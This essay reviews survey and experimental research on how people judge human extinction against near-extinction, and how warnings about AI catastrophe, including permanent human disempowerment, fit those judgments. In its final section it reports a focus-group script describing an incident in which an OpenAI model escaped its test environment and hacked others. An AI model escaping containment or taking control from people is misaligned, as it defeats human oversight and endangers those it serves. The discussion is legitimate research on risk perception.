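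The required likelihoods may also have dropped only because participants wanted to be consistent. Someone who has just given a number for a city can see that the number for the whole world should be lower, and may lower it without feeling any differently about extinction.

Even the lower figure is far higher than a simple count of deaths would justify. Suppose someone cares only about expected deaths, meaning the number of people a disaster would kill multiplied by its probability, and thinks both risks are equally easy to reduce. The two required likelihoods should then produce the same number of expected deaths:

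required likelihood for the world × 8 billion = required likelihood for the city × 1 million

The world has 8,000 times as many people as the city, so the required likelihood for the world should be 8,000 times lower.

| Required likelihood for the city | Matching figure for the world |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) |
| 50% | 0.00625% (1 in 16,000) |
| 10% | 0.00125% (1 in 80,000) |
| 1% | 0.000125% (1 in 800,000) |

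The top row is the highest possible answer for the city, so a person who counts deaths this way and gives any answer should require a likelihood of no more than 0.0125% for the world. The median answer for the world after the city question was 9.5%, which is 760 times as high and implies an expected toll of 760 million deaths.

Participants could have reached such a figure consistently only by requiring 760 million expected deaths before a risk became the world's very highest priority, and it seems unlikely that many had any such total in mind. Someone with that requirement would have to apply it to poverty and disease as well. They might think that even the certain destruction of a city of one million shouldn't be the highest priority, because other problems kill more people over a century, but the question didn't allow for that view, since the highest possible answer was 100%.

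These calculations leave out future generations, and giving those generations any positive weight would lower the required likelihood for the world even further. So neglect of the long-term future can't fully explain the high required likelihoods, because they are far too high even for someone who cares only about the people alive now. They fit better with people's difficulty in scaling their reactions to very large numbers, or with doubts about whether anyone can prevent extinction.

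### Training in expected value

Perhaps people don't know how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. To test this, Coleman and colleagues gave some of the 568 Americans in their other experiment 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. One example described an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands unless people prepared for it, and participants learned that the possible harm justified the cost of preparing. They then did three practice problems with feedback, and 85.4% got at least two right. The researchers told the trained participants to apply the method to the extinction questions that followed.

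The training had almost no effect on required likelihoods or on priorities. The average priority differed between the groups by 0.01 on the seven-point scale, and the data make it unlikely that the training raised the average by more than about a quarter of a point.

The training did unintentionally lower estimates of the chance of extinction this century. The median was 12% without the training and 5% with it. As a result, more of the trained participants (77.0%, compared with 60.9%) required a higher likelihood than they estimated, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Having just learned that an unlikely disaster can still deserve attention, trained participants may have felt less need to call extinction likely in order to express concern. The untrained group may also have been unusual, since the median was 5% in both American surveys, where nobody received any training.

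The lower probability estimates make the unchanged priorities harder to interpret. If someone halves their estimate of the probability of extinction and changes nothing else, the expected harm halves too, so the priority they give extinction should fall, but participants' priorities didn't. Participants may have ignored the arithmetic when they set their priorities, or the training may have led them to take the stakes more seriously and the probability less seriously, with the two effects cancelling out. Coleman and colleagues offer other explanations, including that people were already reasoning roughly in terms of expected value, or that they didn't know how to apply the lesson from volcanoes to extinction.

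### Whether people's priorities are fixed

Coleman and colleagues suggest, based on the two experiments, that people's priorities are "relatively fixed". But the control groups, which received neither intervention, gave very different answers. Both groups were Americans recruited through Prolific, and both compared extinction prevention with the same five current issues. The control group in the city experiment slightly favoured extinction prevention, with an average of 0.54. Two months later, the control group in the training experiment favoured the current issues, with an average of −0.68. That gap of 1.22 points is about 12 times the effect of the city question.

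The surrounding questions may account for the difference. In the city experiment, all participants had just considered a risk that would kill everyone in the world if it happened, and the priority question described extinction as "the entire human population being killed". The training experiment's control group had read nothing so explicit. If the wording caused the difference, people's priorities are quite easy to change, and a vivid description of extinction changes them more than a lesson in arithmetic does. Alternatively, someone may have reversed the sign of one set of results. The 2024 ranking, in which four of the five issues came ahead of extinction, fits the negative figure better. An experiment that randomly assigned the two wordings would show whether wording explains the difference.

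*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a less formal study, polled 89 people who attended a lecture event at Harvard and also found that opinions changed. After the event, attendees agreed more strongly that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, and their median estimate of that risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. They had chosen to attend, most were already worried, and there was no comparison group. They also rated the issue by itself, without having to put it ahead of healthcare or education. The Americans surveyed in 2022 were similarly supportive of extinction prevention when they considered it in isolation.

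### The comparison nobody has repeated

None of the five studies asked people to compare extinction with near-extinction, so the Chinese survey doesn't replicate the 2019 finding. About 70% of the Chinese participants called extinction bad, but that doesn't show how many would judge it uniquely bad. Coleman and colleagues recommend that future research compare extinction prevention with efforts against other catastrophes.

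It's unclear what a Chinese version of the 2019 experiment would find. If people in China expect a better future, as some of the research behind the team's prediction suggests, more of them might judge extinction uniquely bad without prompting, since being told the future would be very good had that effect on people in Britain and the United States. But people who put the chance of extinction this century at 15% may also expect humanity's future to be short, in which case they would see extinction as a smaller loss.

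The city experiment came closest to the missing comparison, because it set extinction beside a disaster with survivors. A city of one million is only one eight-thousandth of humanity, though, and its loss would pose no threat to civilization. Replacing the city with 80% of the world's population would turn required likelihoods into another way of asking Parfit's question. Suppose a person thinks a risk deserves top priority once its probability multiplied by its badness reaches a certain level, and that near-extinction and extinction are equally easy to prevent. Then:

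required likelihood for near-extinction ÷ required likelihood for extinction = 1 + (second difference ÷ first difference)

Extinction is uniquely bad for this person if the ratio is greater than 2. Someone who requires a 30% chance of extinction would have to require more than a 60% chance of near-extinction. If they cared only about deaths, the second difference would be a quarter of the first, and they would require 37.5%. This method would show how much worse people consider extinction without asking them which "difference" is greater, a question that some may answer by subtracting percentages. It would work only if people adjusted their percentages sensibly, and the city experiment gives little reason to expect that they would. It also couldn't identify this view in anyone who required more than a 50% chance of extinction, because twice that would exceed 100%.

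No independent team appears to have repeated the 2019 comparison, and it appears to have been run only in English. Schubert, Caviola and Faber ran the studies with British, American and student samples, as well as the five supplementary studies they mention. Caviola also co-wrote the 2026 article with three other researchers, so the later evidence on how bad people find extinction is not fully independent either.

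Other surveys have covered related questions. For *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to describe in their own words what they considered the most likely causes of extinction. Their answers can show which dangers come to mind, but not how people would compare a disaster that kills everyone with one that leaves survivors.

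The Oregon Research Institute (ORI) began a larger project, *The End of the World*, in May 2025, with funding from the US National Science Foundation until April 2028. It starts from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it. The researchers plan nationally representative surveys and experiments, supported by focus groups and by interviews about how people understand the questions. ORI calls this the first systematic study of the issue, which gives little credit to the 2019 experiments. But representative samples would improve on paid volunteers from survey websites, and the interviews could help explain why some people rank extinction above near-extinction or call it neither good nor bad.

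The project will examine responses to extinction itself and to global catastrophes that might lead to it. It will also study how people weigh action on these dangers against action on basic needs and less catastrophic hazards. The 2019 question would be easy to include, but ORI's summary mainly covers perceived risk, support for policies, and people's intentions to protect themselves or look for information. It doesn't mention a comparison of how bad the outcomes would be.

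## Whether the default judgment is an oversight or a considered value

Most people in the 2019 control condition chose the first difference, but their reasons remain in dispute. They may have overlooked the future, considered it and put the living first, or had no view until they were asked. The explanation matters for policy because better information could correct an oversight, while governments have some reason to respect a considered value. They can take little guidance from answers people made up on the spot.

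All three explanations could be partly true. If neither the reminder nor the promise of a very good future turned anyone away from judging extinction uniquely bad, about a quarter of the British participants made that judgment without a prompt, another quarter needed only the reminder, and a further quarter needed the promise. The rest would have chosen the first difference whatever they read.

### People may overlook the future

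Schubert and colleagues lean towards the view that the default judgment is an oversight. They write that the control answers don't necessarily reflect people's "well-considered views", because people often fail to consider the long-term consequences of extinction. They suggest that more careful reflection might lead more people to Parfit's answer.

The best argument that the default judgment is an oversight is that people already hold values that support Parfit's conclusion. Coleman and colleagues found that people prefer a long human history to a short one with the same number of person-years, and people also endorse a duty to future generations when a survey lists it. Someone with those values who judges the first difference to be greater because they never thought about the future has made a mistake by their own standards. Pointing this out would help them apply the values they already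 hold.

If the default judgment is an oversight, a reminder about the future should change many answers, the change should last, and further thought should strengthen it. The reminder did change many answers. Caviola and colleagues also found that instructions to think hard moved judgments about welfare slightly towards the total view. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still chose the first difference after the reminder, and they hadn't overlooked the future unless they skimmed the reminder.

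### People may put the living first

Several philosophers think extinction would be bad mainly because of what it would do to people who actually exist. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births.

In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong the species belong to the people alive near its end. Many of their projects need later generations to continue them, so an imminent end would make those projects much less valuable. People who lived thousands of years earlier would lose far less. Some generation has to be the last, because the universe will eventually become too cold for life, but each generation that faces this loss has a reason to postpone it. The people who would then be last have no matching reason to object,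 because they would otherwise never have existed.

Handfield's account doesn't settle Parfit's question, because extinction adds a loss for the living that near-extinction may not. As an illustration, suppose that future people have no weight and that the survivors of near-extinction would carry on everyone's projects. Let *p* be how bad it is for a person if their projects end with humanity, as a share of how bad it is to die. With 8 billion people alive and 80% dying in the near-extinction catastrophe:

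First difference = 6.4 billion deaths

Second difference = 1.6 billion deaths + *p* × 8 billion

A person who cares only about the living can agree with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad, but only if they think the end of their projects would be more than 60% as bad as their own death (*p* > 0.6). Presumably few people think that.

If the control answers express a priority for the living, they should be stable, and people should be able to defend them. The zebra result fits such a priority as well as it fits an oversight. Schubert and colleagues treat strong feeling for human victims as a distraction from the future. But someone who thinks living humans have stronger claims than living zebras would also answer the human and zebra questions differently, and would regard the difference as correct.

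The good-future result rules out an absolute priority for most people, but not a priority that a good enough future can outweigh.

### Whether existential risk research reflects common values

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field that studies existential risk relies on values most people don't share. They call its dominant outlook the Techno-Utopian Approach and say it combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism (which sees value in moving beyond present human biology) and strong longtermism (which holds that in some situations we may have to choose whatever is best for the very long run).

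Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which ties the potential of intelligent life to technological maturity. Under this definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress both count as existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it strange to put those outcomes in the same category.

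Cremer and Kemp are probably right that few people accept all of these views together, though their direct evidence is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. The second survey doesn't show how many other people agree with transhumanists, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows.

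The argument also doesn't show that most people put the living first. Parfit's judgment about extinction requires neither transhumanism nor a wish to settle space. Someone who would be happy for humanity to spend a billion quiet years on Earth also has good reason to think extinction uniquely bad. Cremer and Kemp themselves read the 2019 study as showing some overlap between the views of the public and specialists, though the overlap depends heavily on how the survey frames the question. They add that an unrepresentative view can still be right.

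### People may have no settled view

The remaining possibility, suggested by Schubert's remark about unstable views, is that people have several relevant feelings, such as horror at the deaths and sadness at the end of human culture, but no fixed way of weighing them. Their answers would then depend on which feeling the wording brings to mind.

In Reinstein's summary of The Unjournal's evaluations, the anonymous economist raises a similar worry about the experiments on imaginary populations. Participants had no experience of choosing between populations, so their answers might reflect social norms or what they thought was appropriate to say. The economist notes that this problem affects every version of a question, so it threatens the baseline figures more than the differences between versions. In the 2019 study, the rise from 23% to 50% would then be more trustworthy than the 23% baseline,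 which is the figure Parfit's prediction was about.

The main evidence that people have no settled view is how much their answers changed, and the contradictory answers Coleman and colleagues collected about whether preventing extinction should come first. The main evidence against it is that most people in all three control samples judged the first difference to be greater. But that agreement shows only that different people had a similar first impression of the same words. Everyone read about the percentage killed and nothing about the future, so even people with no settled view might mostly have given the same answer.

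Coleman and colleagues describe priorities as "relatively fixed", which seems to count against both this explanation and the idea of an oversight. But their two interventions taught people about scale and expected value, and neither asked anyone to think about future generations. People could resist changing where they rank extinction among political issues and still be unsure how much worse it is than near-extinction.

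### What reflection can show

The link between Cognitive Reflection Test scores and Parfit's answer can't show that the answer is correct. Anyone can check the test's bat-and-ball problem by adding up the prices, but there is no similar way to check how much a future life matters. Two people could reason flawlessly about Parfit's outcomes and still disagree because they started from different values. Reflection is better at catching oversights, such as forgetting that survivors might have descendants, than at settling such disagreements.

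The link is also too weak to suggest that reflection alone would lead most people to judge extinction uniquely bad. Even if the British correlation were entirely causal, three more correct answers on the test would raise a person's chance of making that judgment from 20% to about 28%.

The reminder also doesn't amount to balanced reflection, because Schubert and colleagues printed "the long-term consequences" in bold and gave the deaths no similar emphasis. They could fairly reply that the outcomes already stated the death tolls, so the reminder only supplied what was missing. But participants could read "80%" without thinking about 6.4 billion deaths.

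### Tests that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would randomly give people a passage about the victims, a passage about the future, both or neither, and vary the order for those who see both. Researchers would need nearly 400 people who pass the ranking step in each group to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points between two groups. The table shows, for each explanation, the results to expect if it were true of most people.

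| Test | People overlook the future | People put the living first | People have no settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress the victims only | Little change from the control | Little change from the control | Fewer judge extinction uniquely bad |
| Stress victims and future | Many more judge it uniquely bad | Little change from the control | Answers depend on order and emphasis |
| Discuss it in groups | Most groups move towards Parfit | Most people keep their answer and can defend it | Groups move in different directions |
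| Ask again weeks later | The change lasts | The original answer returns | Answers change in both directions |

Researchers would have to choose speakers and briefing papers for the group discussions carefully, since a one-sided briefing would repeat the problem with the reminder. Participants should also answer privately before and after the discussion, because people can go along with a confident speaker in public without being persuaded.

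Repeated questioning seems a promising way to tell whether the default judgment is an oversight or a considered value. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged pairs of cases that were morally equivalent but looked different, then judged them again. In the largest experiment, 1,313 people each judged five pairs, and 62% of the paired judgments were inconsistent at first. In the second round, people reduced 63% of those inconsistencies, including 46% that they removed entirely.

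People answered more consistently when they saw the paired cases side by side. The researchers scored each person's inconsistency by adding up the gaps between their paired answers, from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 25. The average score fell from 5.11 to 3.68 among people who saw the cases one at a time again, and from 5.10 to 2.98 among those who saw each pair on one screen. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent made no clear further difference. If people had been answering at random, the average would have stayed about the same, so the drop suggests that they cared about treating like cases alike.

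Researchers could do the same with extinction by describing the middle outcome once as a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and once as one that one in five people survive. The facts are identical, so anyone who changes their answer about which difference is greater has been swayed by the wording. Seeing both descriptions together would let them decide which answer they stand by. This would measure how settled their view is but not whether it is correct, since people can become consistent by moving in either direction.

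Schönegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, used a method that could reveal more about people's reasons. Their 600 participants could endorse general principles about population ethics and then judged particular cases. When a judgment conflicted with a principle, participants could drop the principle, change the judgment or leave the conflict unresolved. In a study of extinction, some people would probably endorse the principle that an outcome can't be bad unless it is bad for someone, but still judge that something has gone wrong when a pill makes everyone happy but infertile, as in Glover's case. Those who then gave up the principle would turn out to care about the lost future, while those who kept it and changed their judgment would have a considered reason for putting the living first.

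### What philosophers think

Philosophers have had more time to reflect than survey participants, so their answers could show whether long reflection tends to lead to Parfit's view. In *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post apparently from July 2021 on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Émile P. Torres invited professors and students to take an anonymous survey of about 50 questions. The invitation included questions such as whether extinction would be good, bad or neutral, whether causing it would be wrong, and whether it matters if everyone chooses it freely, but it didn't mention a comparison with near-extinction.

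Readers criticised the survey's wording. One pointed out that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with people. Another chose "neither agree nor disagree" for many items because they seemed to require impossible forecasts. Torres replied that many philosophers had reviewed the survey beforehand without complaint.

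The survey's results don't appear to have been published. Torres's CV, which has entries up to 2026, lists several papers on the ethics of extinction, but none of them presents the survey, and it lists no articles under review. Volunteers from one website's readership would in any case have been a poor sample of the profession.

Published work at least shows that philosophers disagree. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that many assume extinction would be bad or wrong, while others ask whether it would be and why. Roberts, Handfield and Finneron-Burns have thought about the question for years, as Parfit and McMahan did, but reached different conclusions. Reflection may well lead more of the public to judge extinction uniquely bad, but there is little reason to expect that everyone would.

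### How much weight lay judgments should carry

Cremer and Kemp make a strong case for giving the public a say. Everyone bears the risk of extinction, so everyone has a claim to help decide which risks are worth taking. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones. They expect ordinary citizens to block extreme proposals, such as sacrificing a billion people for a tiny increase in the chance of a utopia. They argue that experts need strong arguments to dismiss the public's moral intuitions.

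However, they recommend deliberation as well as surveys, and the 2019 control answers involved no deliberation. Diversity also helps most when people make different mistakes. If most people forget the future, adding up their answers will preserve the error. Future generations, who have the most to lose from extinction, can't take part at all, so the living would be deciding how much future people count while having their own interests at stake.

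Caviola, who helped run most of the experiments on this subject, has warned against simply accepting people's intuitive answers or basing policy on them, because the answers are mostly uninformed, often inconsistent and dependent on framing. Caviola and colleagues still consider the answers useful, because knowing what produces an intuition can help people decide whether to keep it. This knowledge helps when the cause is plainly irrelevant, such as the order of two sentences. It helps less when the cause is sympathy with the victims, because people disagree about whether sympathy distorts the judgment or is the right response to billions of deaths.

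People's choices about how to reduce risks deserve less deference than their values. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025), based on 2,072 participants, found that people give too few resources to the risks that humanity is least likely to survive. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 50% chance of surviving another, independent one, so that its chance of surviving both is 45%. Raising the 90% to 100% increases the overall chance to 50%, but raising the 50% to 60% increases it to 54%. A government could respect the public's wish to survive and still leave this calculation to specialists.

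For many policies, the government doesn't need to know whether extinction is uniquely bad. Preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone is worth a great deal even if only the 8 billion deaths count. The question matters more for something like a refuge that could keep 10,000 people alive through any catastrophe. It would save only about one in 800,000 of the people now alive, so nearly all its value would come from giving humanity a chance to recover. People who still judge the first difference to be greater after hearing both sides would have good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

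## Which descriptions of AI catastrophe fit these judgments

Some people warn that artificial intelligence could kill everyone now alive, and others warn that humanity could lose its long future. Both warnings can refer to the same event but emphasize different losses. A third warning is about a different event, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems.

None of the experiments on how bad people find extinction tested these descriptions. The table matches each one with the closest evidence.

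| Description | What would make it seem especially bad | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone now alive | Concern about deaths | Control condition, 2019 |
| Humanity loses its long future | Attention to the future, and an expectation that it will be good | Reminder and good-future conditions, 2019 |
| People survive but permanently lose control | Concern about self-government, or about life under AI | None |

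### AI kills everyone now alive

A warning that AI could kill you and everyone you know best fits the default judgment. Most people in the 2019 control condition judged the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction to be greater than the difference between near-extinction and extinction, as they would if they were thinking mainly about deaths. The warning doesn't require them to hold any view about future people.

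By the same reasoning, though, it matters less whether AI kills everyone or only most people. For someone who counts only deaths, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity is 80% as bad as extinction. Such a person has nearly as much reason to fear a pandemic that someone designs with AI, even if it leaves survivors. The description fits the view that extinction would be terrible, but it gives people no reason to find extinction uniquely bad.

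Even people who care about the distant future might see little difference between extinction and near-extinction if they expect an AI to prevent the survivors from recovering. After an asteroid impact, survivors could start rebuilding once conditions improved, but an AI system that had killed 80% of humanity might still be there to stop them.

### Humanity loses its long future

The second description, that AI could end humanity's future, probably isn't enough by itself to lead a clear majority to judge extinction uniquely bad. In the 2019 paper, reminding participants to consider the future didn't produce such a majority, but telling them the future would be very good did. A bare warning about AI is more like the reminder, because it doesn't say the future would be good.

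Adding the promise of a wonderful future is awkward when the subject is AI, because many predictions of such a future depend on AI. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious played scripts about AI to focus groups of American conservatives and liberals. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants didn't believe many of the optimistic script's claims about rapid improvements in health, food production and the economy. A June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries found that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

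AI researchers seem more hopeful than the public. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023, and 68.3% thought AI that outperforms humans at every task was more likely to lead to good long-run outcomes than bad ones. A warning about a lost future may therefore persuade specialists more readily than the public, although the two surveys asked different questions.

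AI systems that outlived humanity might also preserve its knowledge and culture, which the good-future text described as lost. Some people might find that consoling, while others might consider being replaced worse than disappearing. The 2019 results can't show which reaction would be more common.

### People survive but lose control

The 2019 results provide little evidence about how people judge permanent loss of control, because Schubert and colleagues linked survival to possible or certain recovery. Participants compared survival, which might preserve humanity's future, with extinction, which would end it. If AI systems took permanent control, humanity could lose much of what would have made its future good even if everyone survived.

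A small extension of the earlier formula shows how far people could disagree about this outcome. *N* is again the number of people alive, *F* the number of future lives and *w* the weight of one future life against one present death. Let *a* be how bad losing control is for a person now alive, as a share of how bad it is to die, and let *k* be the share of the value of future lives that humanity loses. Then:

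Permanent loss of control = *aN* + *kwF*

Extinction = *N* + *wF*

The value of *k* would be close to 0 if people lived well under AI rule and didn't mind it. It would exceed 1 if their lives were so miserable that it would be better if nobody lived them. The table uses invented values of 0.2 for *a* and 0.5 for *k*, with 8 billion people alive and 99 billion future lives. The results are in billions of present deaths.

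| Outcome | Future lives count fully (*w* = 1) | Only people now alive count (*w* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% die and the survivors recover | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Permanent loss of control | 51.1 | 1.6 |
| Extinction | 107 | 8 |

Someone who gives future lives full weight would find permanent loss of control about eight times as bad as the catastrophe that kills 80%, while someone who counts only the living would find it a quarter as bad. The two would rank these outcomes in opposite orders even if they agreed about what AI rule would be like.

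Most participants chose the first difference even in the 2019 sterilization version, where nobody was killed. People can therefore take a non-fatal harm to the living very seriously, and they may feel the same about losing control. So even though people focus on deaths by default, most may not side with the second person. People who value humanity's continuation for its own sake do have a reason to find loss of control less bad than extinction, because the species would continue.

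### Expert surveys that combine two outcomes

The best-known survey of AI researchers, by Grace and colleagues, asked about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so it doesn't separate extinction from loss of control. Each researcher saw at most one of three versions of the question.

| Possible cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
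|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A researcher who answered 5% may have thought there was a 4.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. With 8 billion people alive, the first view implies 392 million expected deaths from extinction and the second implies 8 million. Grace and colleagues present the results under a heading that mentions only extinction, so readers can easily take the median answer, 5%, as an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

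Combining the outcomes makes sense for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term potential, since either could destroy it. It makes less sense for someone who cares mainly about deaths, because extinction kills everyone and disempowerment may kill nobody. Respondents may also read "similarly" to mean that disempowerment is about as severe as extinction. Grace and colleagues call these outcomes "as bad as human extinction" in their abstract, but it is unclear whether the public would agree.

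The answers show how much wording matters. Extinction caused by human inability to control AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet the mean answer to the second question, which mentioned loss of control, was 3.2 percentage points higher, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

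Other researchers have reused the combined wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, attendees at the Harvard lecture estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment, but the question about global priorities mentioned only extinction. After the event, 96% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their high probability estimates and their support for action therefore concern different sets of outcomes, and neither answer shows what they thought about humanity surviving without control.

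### Catastrophes with no named cause

In their 2019 study, Schubert and colleagues described only "a catastrophe", and their participants probably weren't picturing AI, which was not yet widely discussed because ChatGPT hadn't been released. Even in the 2024 survey by Rethink Priorities, only an estimated 9% of British adults named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

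More people might think of AI now. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of these risks, has asked Americans a similar question four times since December 2022. The share naming AI rose from 7% to 12%, then 15%, then 24%. The researcher who reported the results called the method rough, because some participants didn't take every question seriously, but was confident that awareness had risen.

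In their 2026 article, Coleman and colleagues listed advanced AI in some questions as one example of a cause of catastrophe, alongside nuclear war, an asteroid impact and an engineered pandemic. Their results therefore can't show how people judge extinction by AI in particular. They recommend comparing questions about extinction in general with questions about a single cause.

Naming AI as the cause could change people's answers. It might make recovery seem less likely, for the reason given above. Anger at the companies that built the system could make the deaths seem worse. Some people might find the scenario too far-fetched to judge, which is less likely with a nuclear war.

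### What polls about AI and extinction measure

Polls do ask about AI by name, but they measure how worried people are or how likely they think a disaster is. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, though Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

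Far fewer people think extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults used different wording and found a much higher figure, according to a blog post by SmarterArticles (*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026).

| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
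|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Poll reported by Jain | May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will cause human extinction | 27% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | Likely that AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 63% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |

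The gap between 27% and 53% is too large to be explained by sampling error. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and opinion may have changed between the polls, but the wording probably matters too. "Destroy humanity" could mean killing everyone, causing civilization to collapse, or taking away what makes life human.

The Yahoo News/YouGov survey comes closest to separating extinction from loss of control. At least 10% of respondents must have thought AI was likely to escape human control but not to destroy humanity. They didn't say how bad that would be, and humans could lose control of AI for a time without becoming powerless forever.

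Small changes in a question's wording can affect how much concern people report. In YouGov's April 2023 poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race. In a later poll, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead, and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so the second figure should have been at least as high unless opinion had changed. Other polls suggest that concern about AI has been growing, at least among liberals, so people may not think of AI when a question mentions only technology.

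People can believe extinction is likely without treating it as urgent. In the poll Jain reports, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't put it in their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. This fits the American ranking, in which preventing extinction came well behind healthcare and education.

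### Which warnings make people want to act

A description can match what people already believe without persuading them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to take steps such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online on 20 and 21 October 2025, and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

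The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. A message scored above zero if participants picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

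Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the summary by the Centre for Future Generations, therefore overstates the result when it describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

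Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. Without one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, the mental health theme would have scored about zero instead of below it. Different warnings about extinction might have scored better too, although existential risk would have needed a much higher score to match jobs.

The method shows only which messages people prefer to others, because one message in every set of four must rank last, even if all four would make someone sign a petition. People's choices may also reflect what worries them more than what they would do. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. It is therefore less certain that the winning theme would produce the most petition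 signatures or letters.

Trippenbach and colleagues work in campaigning and policy at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want governments to reduce catastrophic risks as well as everyday harms, and argue that campaigns about jobs and children could lead to rules that help with both. They therefore had no obvious reason to want messages about existential risk to fail, although the result supports the strategy they recommend.

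One explanation from Trippenbach and colleagues is that people avoid messages that remind them of death, but their own results don't fit this well. The children theme did well, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Weapons of mass destruction also scored higher than existential risk, though they bring death to mind just as readily. People may instead find extinction by AI harder to picture or believe. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations in the case of AI.

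Doubts about their own influence may also discourage people. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans in 2024 who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, governments scored 5.78 on a seven-point scale and typical citizens only 3.04. Someone with these views could fully believe a warning and still see little point in signing a petition.

The Engagious focus groups suggest that believability is a large part of the problem. In the first round, the script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants then took future catastrophes much more seriously, and many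 were horrified.

Engagious published no scores, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole improvement. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so describing catastrophe in terms of deaths or a lost future may make little difference to support for those rules.

Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with everyday harms, and Engagious studied how to make catastrophe believable. Neither project compared deaths now with the loss of a long human future, and no published experiment from 2026 appears to have done so. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that AI might kill everyone alive, prevent a long human future, or leave people alive but permanently powerless. They could then ask each group how bad and how likely the outcome seems, and offer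 everyone the same real petition to sign.
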